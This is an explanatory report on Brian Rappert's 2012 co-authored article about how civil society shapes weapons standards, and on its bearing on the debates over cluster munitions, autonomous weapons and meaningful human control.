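# Brian Rappert on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

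## Who Brian Rappert is and what Rappert wrote about autonomous weapons

Brian Rappert is a sociologist and professor of science, technology and public affairs at the University of Exeter, in England. Since about 2000 he has studied how governments, armed forces, police and campaigners decide which weapons are acceptable. His connection with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, is mainly through one article. In *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012) asked how people outside government help set the rules on new weapons. Two of Rappert's three co-authors, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, were then running Article 36, a small British campaign group that from 2013 demanded that individual attacks stay under "meaningful human control".

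Rappert has written only a few lines directly about autonomous weapons, all in that article, which he co-wrote with three other people. The article matters for its general account of how a weapon comes to be restricted. He and his co-authors wrote it before diplomats took up autonomous weapons in earnest, so events since then have been a rough test of that account.

### The terms of the debate

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets with no further human decision by matching sensor data to a target profile. The profile is a stored description of what counts as a target, such as a certain shape or heat pattern. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot chooses each target. Writers have also used the term loosely, for anything from remotely piloted aircraft to computer viruses, but this report uses the narrow sense.

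Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep sufficient control over individual attacks. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as sufficient.

International humanitarian law governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Rappert and his co-authors describe it as a balance between military necessity and concern for humanity, which treaties and custom turn into specific rules. Fighters may not cause unnecessary suffering, even to enemy soldiers. They also may not attack indiscriminately, or launch an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

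"Article 36" can refer to a legal provision or a campaign group. The provision, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Lawyers call this check an Article 36 review. The campaign group is a non-governmental organisation that shares the provision's name. The two are easy to confuse in Rappert's case because the 2012 article is largely about the provision and two of its authors came from the group.

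Two treaties come up throughout the debate. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus, so a few determined states can block a proposal. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, negotiated outside the CCW, bans weapons that scatter many small explosive submunitions.

Rappert's account also relies on the ideas of framing and burden of proof. Framing is how people define the problem with a weapon, which affects the remedies they consider. A ban may seem sensible if the problem is how the weapon works, whereas the remedy for soldiers misusing it is training. The burden of proof is the responsibility for making the argument, which falls either on those who want a weapon restricted or on those who want it allowed.

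### Rappert's work on weapons

In *Professor Brian Rappert*, a University of Exeter staff profile that lists publications up to 2023, Rappert names the "social and ethical dilemmas associated with scientific and technical expertise" as a long-term concern. Much of the research took place among police, security officials and diplomats, who withhold a good deal of information. That led Rappert to write about secrecy, and then about absences more generally, such as the questions officials never ask and the grievances that never form.

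Rappert's work on weapons began with devices meant to stop people without killing them. Rappert published *Non-Lethal Weapons as Legitimizing Forces?* in 2003, the year he joined Exeter. The book covers the claims made for these weapons, the evidence on their effects and the prospects for prohibiting them. A case from this period illustrates Rappert's method. Police forces in England and Wales adopted sprays of CS, a chemical irritant, in the mid-1990s, and officials assured the public that the sprays had received scrutiny similar to that given to medicines. Rappert investigated the basis for this assurance. Dymond and Rappert (2015) later recounted in *The Case of ‘Less Lethal’ Weapons* that the judgement of safety rested on separate tests of CS and its solvent, not on tests of the combination that officers would spray at people. There was also little monitoring after the sprays came into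 use, especially for long-term effects.

In the same article, Dymond and Rappert make an argument about names that recurs in much of Rappert's writing. Critics of "non-lethal" weapons put much of their effort into whether the weapons were truly non-lethal. Dymond and Rappert argue that these critics thereby accepted a comparison with firearms that suited the weapons' promoters. The comparison hid the fact that the new devices did more than replace guns; they also changed when people considered force appropriate. A critic can win the argument about the label and miss this larger effect, and any campaign that focuses on one property of a weapon runs the same risk.

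Rappert began working directly with campaigners on the issue of cluster munitions. In 2005 the British organisation Landmine Action published Rappert's report *Out of Balance*, on what the UK government knew about the effects of these weapons on civilians. Moyes was Landmine Action's director of policy before moving to the group Article 36. Rappert and Moyes later wrote together on the cluster munitions ban (2009), the protection of civilians (2010) and, with a third author, explosive weapons and health (2012). *Enhancing International Disarmament*, the University of Exeter's account of the impact of Rappert's research outside academia, credits Rappert with devising a strategy for deciding what the 2008 treaty would prohibit. The university has an incentive to state this claim strongly, but a letter from a former leader of the campaign supports it.

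Rappert spent at least as much time on biological weapons. From 2004 onwards, he and Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford ran more than 130 workshops with over 3,000 working scientists in about 16 countries. The workshops were about "dual use", the possibility that someone could use findings and techniques from ordinary biology for hostile purposes. Most participants had given this little thought.

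Rappert also wrote books on secrecy and ignorance in government, including *Experimental Secrets* (2009) and *How to Look Good in a War* (2012), and published a paper in 2012 on how states managed not to know the death toll of the Iraq War. An older book, *Controlling the Weapons of War* (2006), is the closest to the subject of autonomous weapons because it deals with how people argue for and against prohibiting weapons in general.

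### The 2012 article

The article appeared in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in an issue dated summer 2012. The issue, *New technologies and warfare*, included two pieces directly about autonomous weapons, one by Peter Asaro on banning them and one by Noel Sharkey on why autonomous robot warfare is avoidable. Rappert and his co-authors wrote about a more general subject.

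Moyes was managing partner of the group Article 36 and an honorary fellow at Exeter. Nash was the group's director and had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, the international campaign behind the 2008 treaty. Anna Crowe, the fourth author, had worked as a government lawyer in New Zealand and had just finished a master's degree at Harvard Law School. All four signed the article, and their biographical notes don't show who did what, so a reader can't safely treat any one sentence as Rappert's own view rather than one Rappert was willing to sign.

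They asked what civil society can contribute to standards on new weapons, and what the need for that contribution implies about states. By "civil society" they chiefly meant non-governmental organisations, alone or in coalitions. They started with a problem that campaigners do not always like to discuss. Declaring one way of killing illegitimate also affirms that others are legitimate, so a successful campaign against one weapon may lend unintended approval to the rest. They also doubted that humanitarian law alone does enough, because civilians still die in large numbers during and after wars, and restricting a weapon takes great effort once armies have widely deployed it.

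The first and longer half of the article sets out five roles that civil society has played:

- gathering information about what weapons do;
- analysing it;
- framing the problem;
- "redefining", which means changing the wider approach within which people discuss weapons at all;
- communicating the results and representing those whom the weapons harm.

The authors acknowledge that each role has weak points. For example, organisations that speak for victims often have no clear mandate to do so.

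The second half of the article covers the official counterpart to this work, the Article 36 review. Few states were known to carry out such reviews, and those that did tended to interpret the duty narrowly and work in secret. The article's main recommendation is therefore that campaigners focus on the review process itself instead of responding to each new weapon. Half the authors had an interest in this recommendation, because they ran an organisation named after Article 36. However, readers can check the factual complaint behind it for themselves, because it draws on a count of states with known review procedures.

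The authors mention autonomous weapons twice. The introduction lists "autonomous military robots", hostile software and directed energy weapons as examples of technology for which it is unclear whether any mechanism exists to keep it within common ideas of right and wrong. Later, when discussing framing, the authors list a few objections people might raise to autonomous weapons, one of which is that the weapons may violate "an assumption of human control over lethal decisions".

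Those words are not enough evidence to trace the idea of meaningful human control to Rappert, though in hindsight they look like an early version of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the article. The authors offered the point as one of several framings that might catch on, without predicting that it would, and they proposed no requirement based on it. The thought was also not new. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that early documents on these weapons already referred to human control.

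### Rappert and the group Article 36

Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the discussion through reports and policy papers that it began to circulate in 2013. In them, the group argued for meaningful human control over individual attacks as a legal requirement. On its staff and board page, as of September 2025, Article 36 states that Moyes promoted meaningful human control "as an organising term in discussions on autonomy in weapons systems". Until 2024, Moyes also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

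Rappert is not among the staff or board members on that page, which shows only that Rappert held no listed post in 2025. This is weak evidence of distance from the group, because Nash, who directed it in 2012, is not listed either. Rappert's documented ties to the group are personal and academic. Rappert has several joint publications with Moyes and one with Nash, and Moyes still held an honorary fellowship at Exeter in 2025. These ties do not make Rappert a spokesman for the group or show that Rappert holds its later positions.

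Rappert's own later work turned to other subjects. Rappert next used the five roles in the 2015 article with Abi Dymond, which applies them to Tasers, irritant sprays and acoustic devices and does not discuss autonomous weapons. The University of Exeter list has well over a hundred entries up to 2023, and none of their titles mentions autonomous weapons. The closest is a 2019 handbook chapter, "Can the law regulate the humanitarian effects of technologies?" Titles are only a rough guide, since the title of the 2012 article does not mention autonomous weapons either.

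Rappert has no known writing on autonomous weapons from after 2023. Rappert (2025), in *Revelations*, examines how people reveal truths, in settings that range from leaks and scandals to stage magic, which Rappert had taken up and written about in an earlier book. The abstract and chapter titles of *Revelations* do not mention weapons.

The case for reading Rappert on autonomous weapons rests on the article's general account of campaigns against weapons and on who helped write it. Moyes and Nash had come from one successful campaign when they and Rappert set down how they thought such campaigns work. Within about a year, their group was running another. There is no evidence that they used the article as a plan, but its vocabulary carried over to some degree. In 2014 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a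 discussion paper that weighs the strengths and weaknesses of meaningful human control as a "framing concept". Two years earlier, Rappert and his co-authors had included their few lines on autonomous weapons in their discussion of framing.

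## How the case against a weapon is made

To get a weapon restricted, campaigners have to show that it causes harm, explain what is wrong with that harm and persuade governments to act. Rappert and colleagues describe five roles. The broadest is redefining, which can mean making states argue for what a treaty should allow instead of what it should forbid. The other four are used to build the case against a particular weapon, and they depend on each other. How people frame a problem affects which data they collect, and those data limit the arguments they can make.

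### Gathering information

Campaigners can press governments to release what they know, but they often have to collect data themselves, because states that use a weapon rarely count its victims. The US and the UK produced no figures for civilian deaths after they invaded Iraq in 2003, so a non-governmental organisation, Iraq Body Count, compiled a list, largely from media reports. It could then sort the deaths by perpetrator and type of weapon, the kind of detail needed to make a case against a particular weapon.

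Rappert and his co-authors pose three questions about the information used to make a case against a weapon. "Information about what?" concerns what to measure. A count of people killed directly by weapons leaves out those who die later because the war cut them off from medical care, and much of the argument over the Iraqi death toll came from people measuring different things. "Information with what assurance?" concerns reliability. The once widely repeated claim that there were 110 million landmines in the ground was based on limited data. Opponents can easily attack such claims, although governments have often criticized campaigners' figures without offering their own. "Information when?" is the hardest question for new weapons, because the evidence against older ones came from people they had already injured.

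*Out of Balance* (Rappert, 2005) showed how little a government may know about the effects of its own weapons. Rappert searched the UK parliamentary record since 1990 for mentions of cluster munitions and found more than 900 entries. Ministers had repeatedly assured Parliament that British use of these weapons struck the right balance between military need and risk to civilians. Yet in July 2003, when an MP asked what reviews the Ministry of Defence had made of casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan, the minister answered that it had made none. By May 2004 clearance teams in the British-led sector of Iraq had dealt with about 5,800 submunitions, but the ministry had no breakdown by type or country of origin, so it could not tell how many were British.

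The ministry also disregarded some of the data it did have. Ministers kept telling Parliament that about 5% of the bomblets in the BL755 cluster bomb failed to explode, but one minister's figures for the 1982 Falklands War implied a rate of about 9.5%. British forces dropped 106 or 107 of these bombs, each holding 147 bomblets, and teams later cleared 1,492 unexploded bomblets. The true rate may have been higher, since the teams may not have found every bomblet.

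The law requires an attacker to weigh the civilian harm it can foresee, and lawyers disagreed about whether the later effects of cluster munitions were foreseeable. Rappert pointed out that a government could treat its own failure to study those effects as evidence that they were unforeseeable.

Ministers countered that other weapons would require more explosive to cover the same area and might endanger civilians more. Rappert replied that they had produced no analysis to support this. The report has limits too, since its publisher, Landmine Action, was campaigning for a moratorium, and parliamentary answers do not reveal everything a ministry knows. Moyes (2007) noted in *UXO and proportionality assessments* that the ministry had told Landmine Action it already considered unexploded munitions when judging whether an attack was proportionate. Officials may well have done so, but without casualty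 data they had little to check their judgement against.

*Counting the dead and making the dead count* (Rappert, 2021) describes something similar in the official response to deaths in Iraq. A 2004 study in *The Lancet* estimated that 98,000 more Iraqis had died than would have died without the war. The foreign secretary criticised the study's data, but also said that a reliable count would often be impossible. After a second study in 2006 put the figure at 655,000, civil servants noted internally that its data were better. In public, ministers dropped the criticism of the data and said that estimates varied with the method. British forces had kept records of Iraqis who died in their major operations, but nobody had collated them. The 655,000 figure was far above other estimates, so there were grounds for caution, but doubts about one count are a poor reason not to attempt another.

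In both cases Rappert studied something officials had not done. *Sensing Absence* (Rappert, 2015) discusses how to study such gaps and distinguishes several ways people overlook things. They can be blind to an issue because it doesn't concern them, blinded to parts of it because they focus on other parts, or blinded by it because it distracts them from something else. Rappert also warns that saying something is missing depends on an expectation that it should be there. That expectation was easy to defend for cluster munitions, since ministers claimed to have weighed the harm.

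It is harder to know what evidence to expect for a weapon that armies have barely used. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded only after the weapons had been widely used and had caused many civilian casualties. Campaigners who hope to prevent such casualties from a new weapon need other information, such as technical details of how it finds its targets. Several organisations had already asked for such details about "sensor-fuzed" munitions, which use sensors to detect targets.

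Autonomous weapons pose a further problem because a wound does not show whether a person chose the target. The political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes a dispute over the Kargu-2, a small attack drone. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. STM had earlier advertised the drone as having an autonomous mode, which suggests it may be able to attack without supervision but does not establish that it did so in Libya.

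### Analysing the information

Even good data are not enough to decide whether a weapon is acceptable. Whether suffering is "unnecessary" or civilian losses are "excessive" depends on the military advantage, and officials and legal scholars disagree about what these terms mean. The ICRC's SIrUS project, set out in 1997, tried to determine which weapons cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Rappert and his co-authors suggest that the project relied too heavily on data to make such decisions. Medical data can be used to compare the severity of the wounds that different weapons cause, but not to determine how severe a wound a particular military gain justifies.

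Analysts also begin with assumptions about which injuries matter. Explosives that tear flesh off their victims attract little comment because people regard such injuries as a normal part of war. White phosphorus attracts much more comment, even if conventional explosives kill and injure far more civilians. Campaigners therefore have to choose between the weapon that seems most shocking and the one that does the most damage, and they may choose badly if they only follow public horror.

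Analysis helps most when negotiators already agree on what matters and disagree about a fact. During the talks on the cluster munitions treaty, some proposed that submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism would be safe enough. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined the reliability of one such submunition. Its authors were a private consultant, the chief scientist of Norway's defence research institute and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, so the findings did not come only from campaigners. The study drew on work in southern Lebanon, where teams were still finding unexploded M85s in October 2007. According to Rappert and his co-authors, it directly challenged the proposal and helped policymakers to decide. One of those co-authors, Moyes, had edited the study, so this praise isn't wholly independent, but their article cites UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty,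 in support.

### Framing the problem

Rappert and his co-authors list five grounds on which people have called for controls on weapons:

- the way the weapon works makes it likely to hit the wrong people;
- it has a record of hitting the wrong people;
- it harms even its intended targets in the wrong way, as blinding lasers do;
- it damages the environment, infrastructure or economy long after the war;
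- it ends up in the wrong hands.

The main objection to a weapon can change over time. In the 1970s, diplomats who wanted to restrict cluster munitions talked about the wounds the fragments caused, including to soldiers. That concern barely featured in the 2008 ban, which was mostly about civilians. Campaigners also have to decide how closely the harm is tied to the technology. If a weapon causes unacceptable harm in all circumstances, there is a strong case for banning it, but if it does so only in some, governments can reply that rules on its use are enough.

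For autonomous weapons, the authors suggest three possible objections without working out what each would require. One is that a weapon that attacks on the basis of sensors and algorithms will tend to hit the wrong people. This objection supports limiting where armies may use such weapons and against what targets, and banning any that cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. It would lose force if tests in realistic conditions showed that the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) describes a debate on this point. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to be more humane because they feel no fear, hatred or desire for revenge. Others doubt that a machine can judge whether an armed person is a fighter or whether there are civilians in a group. If the optimists are right, this objection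 could become an argument for using the weapons.

Another objection is that nobody may be properly accountable when an attack goes wrong. Responsibility could fall on programmers, commanders, operators or politicians, and each could blame the others. The natural remedy, which need not involve a ban, is to assign responsibility in advance and require records that allow investigators to reconstruct an attack. Evidence that courts or armies could identify and punish the people responsible would weaken the objection, as would evidence that accountability is no better for other weapons. On the latter point, the authors note that people had raised similar concerns about drones.

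The last objection is that autonomous weapons may go against "an assumption of human control over lethal decisions". It leads most directly to a rule that a person must make the decision, and to a ban on weapons that make this impossible. Greater accuracy would not answer the objection, since it applies even when the machine hits the right person. But it depends on people holding the assumption. Polls showing that they don't would weaken it, as would a long history of armies using automatic weapons without much protest. Ship-mounted guns such as the American Phalanx, which can track and target incoming missiles automatically, entered service in the late 1970s.

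Campaigners can use all three objections together, but success on one may hurt another. For instance, pressure for better target recognition could produce weapons that hit fewer civilians and need fewer people to control them.

The authors' worry that a campaign against one weapon lends approval to others also applies to autonomous weapons. They warn that concern about new technology may "further normalize" methods of warfare that already need tighter controls, and may draw money and attention away from those methods. In Rappert's later terms, people would be blinded by the issue. If the objection is to machines choosing targets, an airstrike on a crowded street may seem more acceptable because a pilot chose to carry it out.

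### Speaking for other people

Campaigners publish reports, brief journalists and lobby diplomats, often on behalf of people who have no say in which weapons governments buy. When a government introduces a new medicine, its own citizens bear the risk, but Moyes and Nash (2012) point out that governments generally expect the victims of weapons to be in other countries. Those victims can't vote the responsible ministers out of office, so campaigners try to make up for some of the missing accountability.

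Campaigners have to decide whom to represent and how much control to give them. Survivors of cluster munitions campaigned actively for the 2008 treaty, but Rappert and his co-authors warn that campaigns can use victims as figureheads without letting them decide what to say. Campaigners also feel pressure to turn varied experiences into one story that suits the negotiations, which can leave people out. For example, the focus on civilians in 2008 left little room for soldiers.

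Autonomous weapons have no comparable group of known survivors who could correct the campaigners. The reported attack in Libya was on militias, so a campaign that spoke only for civilians would leave out the people targeted in one of the best-known cases.

### Norms that come from military practice

The 2012 article mostly describes standards as something people argue for. Bode and Huelss argue that standards also emerge without debate, as armies develop, test and use weapons. They define a norm as a standard of what is appropriate. Fundamental norms concern what is morally right, and procedural norms concern what works well in an organisation. Over time, people may come to see an efficient procedure as the right one. They argue, for example, that drone strikes became publicly acceptable while their legality was still disputed, partly because drones protect a country's own troops.

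In 2025 Bode applied this argument to human control, using public information about three types of system. At least 89 states have air defence systems, some of which have had autonomous functions since the 1960s. As designers automated more of the work, operators became supervisors who have little to do until they suddenly have to approve an attack. Bode told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that operators sometimes have as little as ten seconds. Loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving into a target, add uncertainty about where the attack will happen. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined could fly for 15 minutes to six hours. Many loitering munitions seem able to attack without human approval, even if their makers say a person stays involved. Decision-support systems, which are not themselves weapons, can suggest targets that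 people then approve with little scrutiny.

Bode concludes that decades of such practice have unintentionally created a norm that accepts reduced human control. This is a serious problem for the objection based on human control, because campaigners may be appealing to an assumption that armies began to abandon long before the campaign started. Campaigners may also persuade every government to endorse "human control" and then find that an operator with ten seconds and an approval button counts as having it.

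Rappert and his co-authors anticipated some of this. They noted that careers and beliefs form around a technology once an organisation adopts it, that gradual change makes it hard to say where a boundary lies, and that people stop noticing harms they consider normal. But they treated these mainly as obstacles to setting standards. They did not consider that military routine might itself set the standard, or determine what a standard means after campaigners have won it. They also discussed gathering information about casualties and technical details, but said little about how operators train and work before anything goes wrong.

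The evidence for Bode's conclusion is stronger on what armies do than on what they think is right. A navy may accept an automatic gun against missiles because nothing else is fast enough, and still object to a machine that hunts people. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that drone practices fall well short of establishing customary law, which requires states to believe that the law requires or permits what they do. Most public reporting on decision-support systems comes from a few cases, chiefly in the US, Ukraine and Israel. Public debate has also had an effect, since governments have endorsed some form of human oversight in several international statements. It seems likely that debate established this principle and that military practice has been shaping what it means.

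Practice can also change for the better. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), by a team led by Bode and including Huelss, repeats the finding that some current practices unintentionally lead people to accept weaker human involvement. The team developed its recommendations with 49 people from technical, military, legal and other fields. They include setting limits on a system before development begins, training everyone who works with it, and passing information between designers and users. The recommendations reflect the participants' experience, and the team has not yet shown that armies following them keep more control in combat.

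## Deciding what a rule forbids: cluster munitions and meaningful human control

Governments that agree a weapon is a problem must still decide which versions of it a rule will forbid. The Convention on Cluster Munitions defines a type of object and bans it, with a few listed exceptions. Meaningful human control depends on how people use a weapon, so the same device can be acceptable in one attack and unacceptable in the next. Rappert had a part in the first approach, and co-author Moyes helped develop the second.

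### Reversing the burden of proof

For years, diplomats tried to separate good cluster munitions from bad ones. In December 2000 Switzerland proposed that submunitions should destroy or disable themselves at least 98% of the time. John Borrie's history of the treaty for UNIDIR quotes an observer who found this self-serving, since Swiss experts were saying informally that no more than 2% of their own submunitions failed. In 2003 the Dutch foreign minister told the meeting that launched the Cluster Munition Coalition that "the world needs better cluster bombs". Even the coalition asked only for a halt until the weapons' humanitarian problems were resolved. That left open what the problems were and whether better fuzes would solve them.

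This approach left critics to prove harm one type of cluster munition at a time. Existing law did little to help them. According to a United Nations legal note on the treaty, claims that cluster munitions were illegal depended mainly on whether they were indiscriminate. A manufacturer could respond to evidence about an old model by offering a new one. Rappert's 2005 report had also shown that a government faced no consequences for failing to collect casualty data, because its critics had to supply the evidence.

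The strategy credited to Rappert reversed this. Negotiators would start with a definition that covered the whole category, and any state that wanted to keep a particular type would have to show why it should be excluded. If the state failed, the weapon stayed banned, so doubt about a weapon's effects, which had favoured its owners, now counted against them. The Oslo Process, the talks that produced the treaty, came to work this way during 2007. Rappert and colleagues repeat Rappert and Moyes's 2009 comparison of this method to "precautionary" environmental rules, under which a regulator can restrict a substance before anyone has proved it harmful. They add that many of the negotiators may not have noticed the change, so it might not carry over to later talks.

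The University of Exeter, which credits Rappert with devising the strategy, made that claim in a national assessment that rewards universities for their influence outside academia. The university cites Borrie's history, which does support the claim that the reversal mattered. Borrie titled the chapter on the months after the first Oslo conference "Shifting the burden of proof", and an earlier section, "Out of balance", has the same title as Rappert's 2005 report.

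It is less certain that the idea began with Rappert. The most direct testimony is the letter from the former campaign leader, who says that Rappert "initiated" the change of approach. Borrie was also involved to some degree, having written a survey for Landmine Action in 2003, and he describes himself as a relative insider to the talks. It is reasonable to credit Rappert with an important part in the strategy, but a campaign of more than 300 organisations and a group of sympathetic governments had to adopt it and make it work.

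### The exception for sensor-guided munitions

Article 2 of the treaty shows what the reversal could and could not do. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then excludes some munitions by function, such as those that dispense smoke or flares and those solely for air defence. The most contentious exclusion covers munitions that meet all of these conditions:

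- the munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not go off;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these conditions. It releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute while scanning the ground with infrared and radar sensors. A submunition that detects something matching an armoured vehicle fires a metal penetrator at it. The gun crew chooses the area, but the sensors determine which vehicle is hit, so each submunition is an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it scatters 40 small warheads and falls under the ban.

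The treaty therefore makes target selection by sensor a condition of the exception. This made sense in 2008 because the negotiators wanted to prevent wide-area effects and unexploded remnants, and a weapon that attacks one detected object and then disables itself should produce less of both. Little evidence existed about how such weapons affected civilians in practice, so the states that wanted the exception won it largely by arguing from the weapons' design. Reversing the burden of proof determines who has to make the argument, but the negotiators still decide what counts as a good one. These negotiators were worried about unexploded bomblets, and the argument they accepted would not satisfy someone who objects to machines selecting targets.

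### How the group Article 36 developed meaningful human control

The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises the group's three requirements for such control. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

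In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) describes the phrase "meaningful human control" as naming the core element that greater autonomy in weapons challenges. Moyes developed a fuller account with the researcher Heather Roff in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), which begins with two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense.

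Roff and Moyes then ask what gives people control over technology in general. They arrive at four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

These elements are less demanding than they may sound. For instance, intervention can come from another automatic system, and "timely" can mean anything from a fraction of a second to days. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that it is a political choice how much of each element is enough.

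Roff and Moyes are firmer about where control must apply. Humanitarian law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions for civilians, and they infer that a person must make a fresh judgement for each attack. In their view, a general who orders a campaign does not control the attacks within it just by giving that order, and a weapon may not move from one attack to another without a human order. But the law does not specify how large an area or how long a period a single attack can cover. If armies counted a week-long search of a province as one attack, one decision could authorise strikes that nobody had foreseen. Roff and Moyes want the requirement for human control to prevent armies from stretching the term this way.

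The group later gave more attention to what a weapon's sensors are set to detect. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee on behalf of the group, Minor (2023) points out that a target profile only approximates a human concept such as "tank", so other objects may match it and a user must know what they are. Minor proposes a treaty that would prohibit weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, as well as weapons that users cannot adequately understand or keep within a limited area and time. The treaty would require users to maintain meaningful human control over all other weapons.

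Maya Brehm makes the case for the ban on targeting people in *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for Article 36. Some of the arguments are about error, since detecting a rifle does not establish that the person holding it is a lawful target. Others would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes, because Brehm considers it degrading to reduce a person to data that sets off a weapon.

Brehm also argues that the burden of proof could shift, so that potential victims would have to avert force instead of attackers having to justify it. An army might respond to the risk of error by clearing an area of civilians and treating it as a danger zone. Anyone still inside might then have to show that they were not a target, although the law presumes a person to be a civilian in case of doubt. Similarly, if medics wore tags that a weapon could read, a medic without a tag might lose protection in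 practice.

### One loitering munition in different attacks

Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radars, and dive into one without further human involvement. Its target profile is a pattern of radar signals. Suppose a commander sends it over ten square kilometres of empty desert for 20 minutes, soon after reconnaissance has found one air defence radar there and no civilians. The commander knows what the weapon will probably hit and what is nearby, and can answer for the decision. The attack plausibly satisfies all four elements, provided the weapon is reliable and there is some way to stop it or make it fail safely.

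Now suppose the commander sends the same weapon over 1,000 square kilometres, including several towns, for the full nine hours. A truck carrying a radar at 40 kilometres an hour could travel about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, but 360 in nine hours. It could stop beside a hospital long after the reconnaissance. The weapon is as reliable as before, but the commander's information is much worse. An operator with a radio link could call off the attack, but would know to do so only if they could see the hospital.

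Changing the duration alone has a smaller effect. Nine hours over the empty desert might be acceptable if nobody could enter, though keeping everyone out could require the kind of closed zone that worries Brehm.

Finally, suppose engineers replace the radar seeker with cameras that look for people carrying rifles. Under the group's proposal, this weapon would be unlawful even if it were limited to the small area and 20 minutes. The four elements alone would not clearly rule it out, since a commander might have good information about who was there. The ban on targeting people therefore goes beyond the requirement for control and needs its own justification.

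### Defining an object or a relation

The comparison of the two methods here is an interpretation, since the 2012 article does not make it. Both methods require the user of force to provide the justification. A state had to justify an exception under the cluster munitions treaty once, during the negotiations, whereas a commander has to be able to justify each attack under meaningful human control.

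The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) combines features of both. It gives the treaty a broad scope to avoid missing any problematic technology, then directs the restrictions at systems that fail the test of meaningful human control. The broad starting category resembles the one in the Oslo Process, but the test for exclusion from it is different.

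An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell, and a state can destroy its stocks. By about 2013, according to the University of Exeter, treaty members had destroyed more than 64 million of over 140 million submunitions. But no one can tell from examining a Harpy in a warehouse whether a commander will have control over it. That depends on the place, the orders, the training and the commander's information, most of which armies keep secret. The ban on targeting people comes closer to a rule about an object, but a target profile can be a piece of software, which is much easier to change than the number of submunitions in a shell.

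Rules about objects have their own weakness, as the sensor-guided exception illustrates. Their criteria address the concerns of their time, and engineers can design weapons to meet those criteria. A rule about control would apply to weapons that nobody has yet thought of.

### Objections and attempts to answer them

Many critics complain that "meaningful human control" is vague. UNIDIR's 2014 paper calls "meaningful" inherently subjective and points out that people use the phrase for control over weapon systems, certain functions or individual attacks. Some would even say that engineers exercise enough control when they design a reliable machine. The same paper gives the usual reply, that treaties also leave "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" undefined. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* calls the phrase a "placeholder", and Roff and Moyes regard "meaningful" as a sign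 that governments still have to settle the details.

This is a convincing defence of using the phrase in negotiations, because its vagueness let states with different views begin a discussion. It is less convincing as a defence of a finished rule. Officials and lawyers have disagreed for decades about when civilian harm is "excessive", and the armed forces usually make the first judgement. If a treaty left "meaningful" equally open, the user would have to justify the attack but could also choose the standard, which would undo much of the reversal.

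Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worried about setting too strict a standard for human control. They mainly objected to a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons. In it, the group demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of quickly stopping an attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They consider a fighter pilot to be in control when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers. They preferred the group Article 36's standard of "adequate" information, which they interpreted as enough to judge whether the attack is lawful.

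The objection succeeds against the robot arms control committee's wording and mostly does not apply to the group Article 36. But Horowitz and Scharre also hold that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armies now use without controversy. Many armies had used cluster munitions for decades, and ministers had defended them as lawful, before most of the world's governments agreed to ban them. Long use shows that a weapon is convenient and perhaps tolerated, but if the burden of proof were reversed, its owners would still have to show that it is acceptable.

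Bode's 2025 argument that military practice has lowered expectations of human control makes this more pressing, since a standard that allows current weapons would also accept those lower expectations. Her argument is probably the strongest recent challenge to the concept. In 2016, Roff and Moyes had already listed the influence of existing practice among the questions for negotiators. Under their second premise, a person who approves attacks without understanding them does not exercise meaningful control, however common that arrangement becomes. This is a partial answer, because it leaves open how much understanding is enough when an operator has ten seconds.

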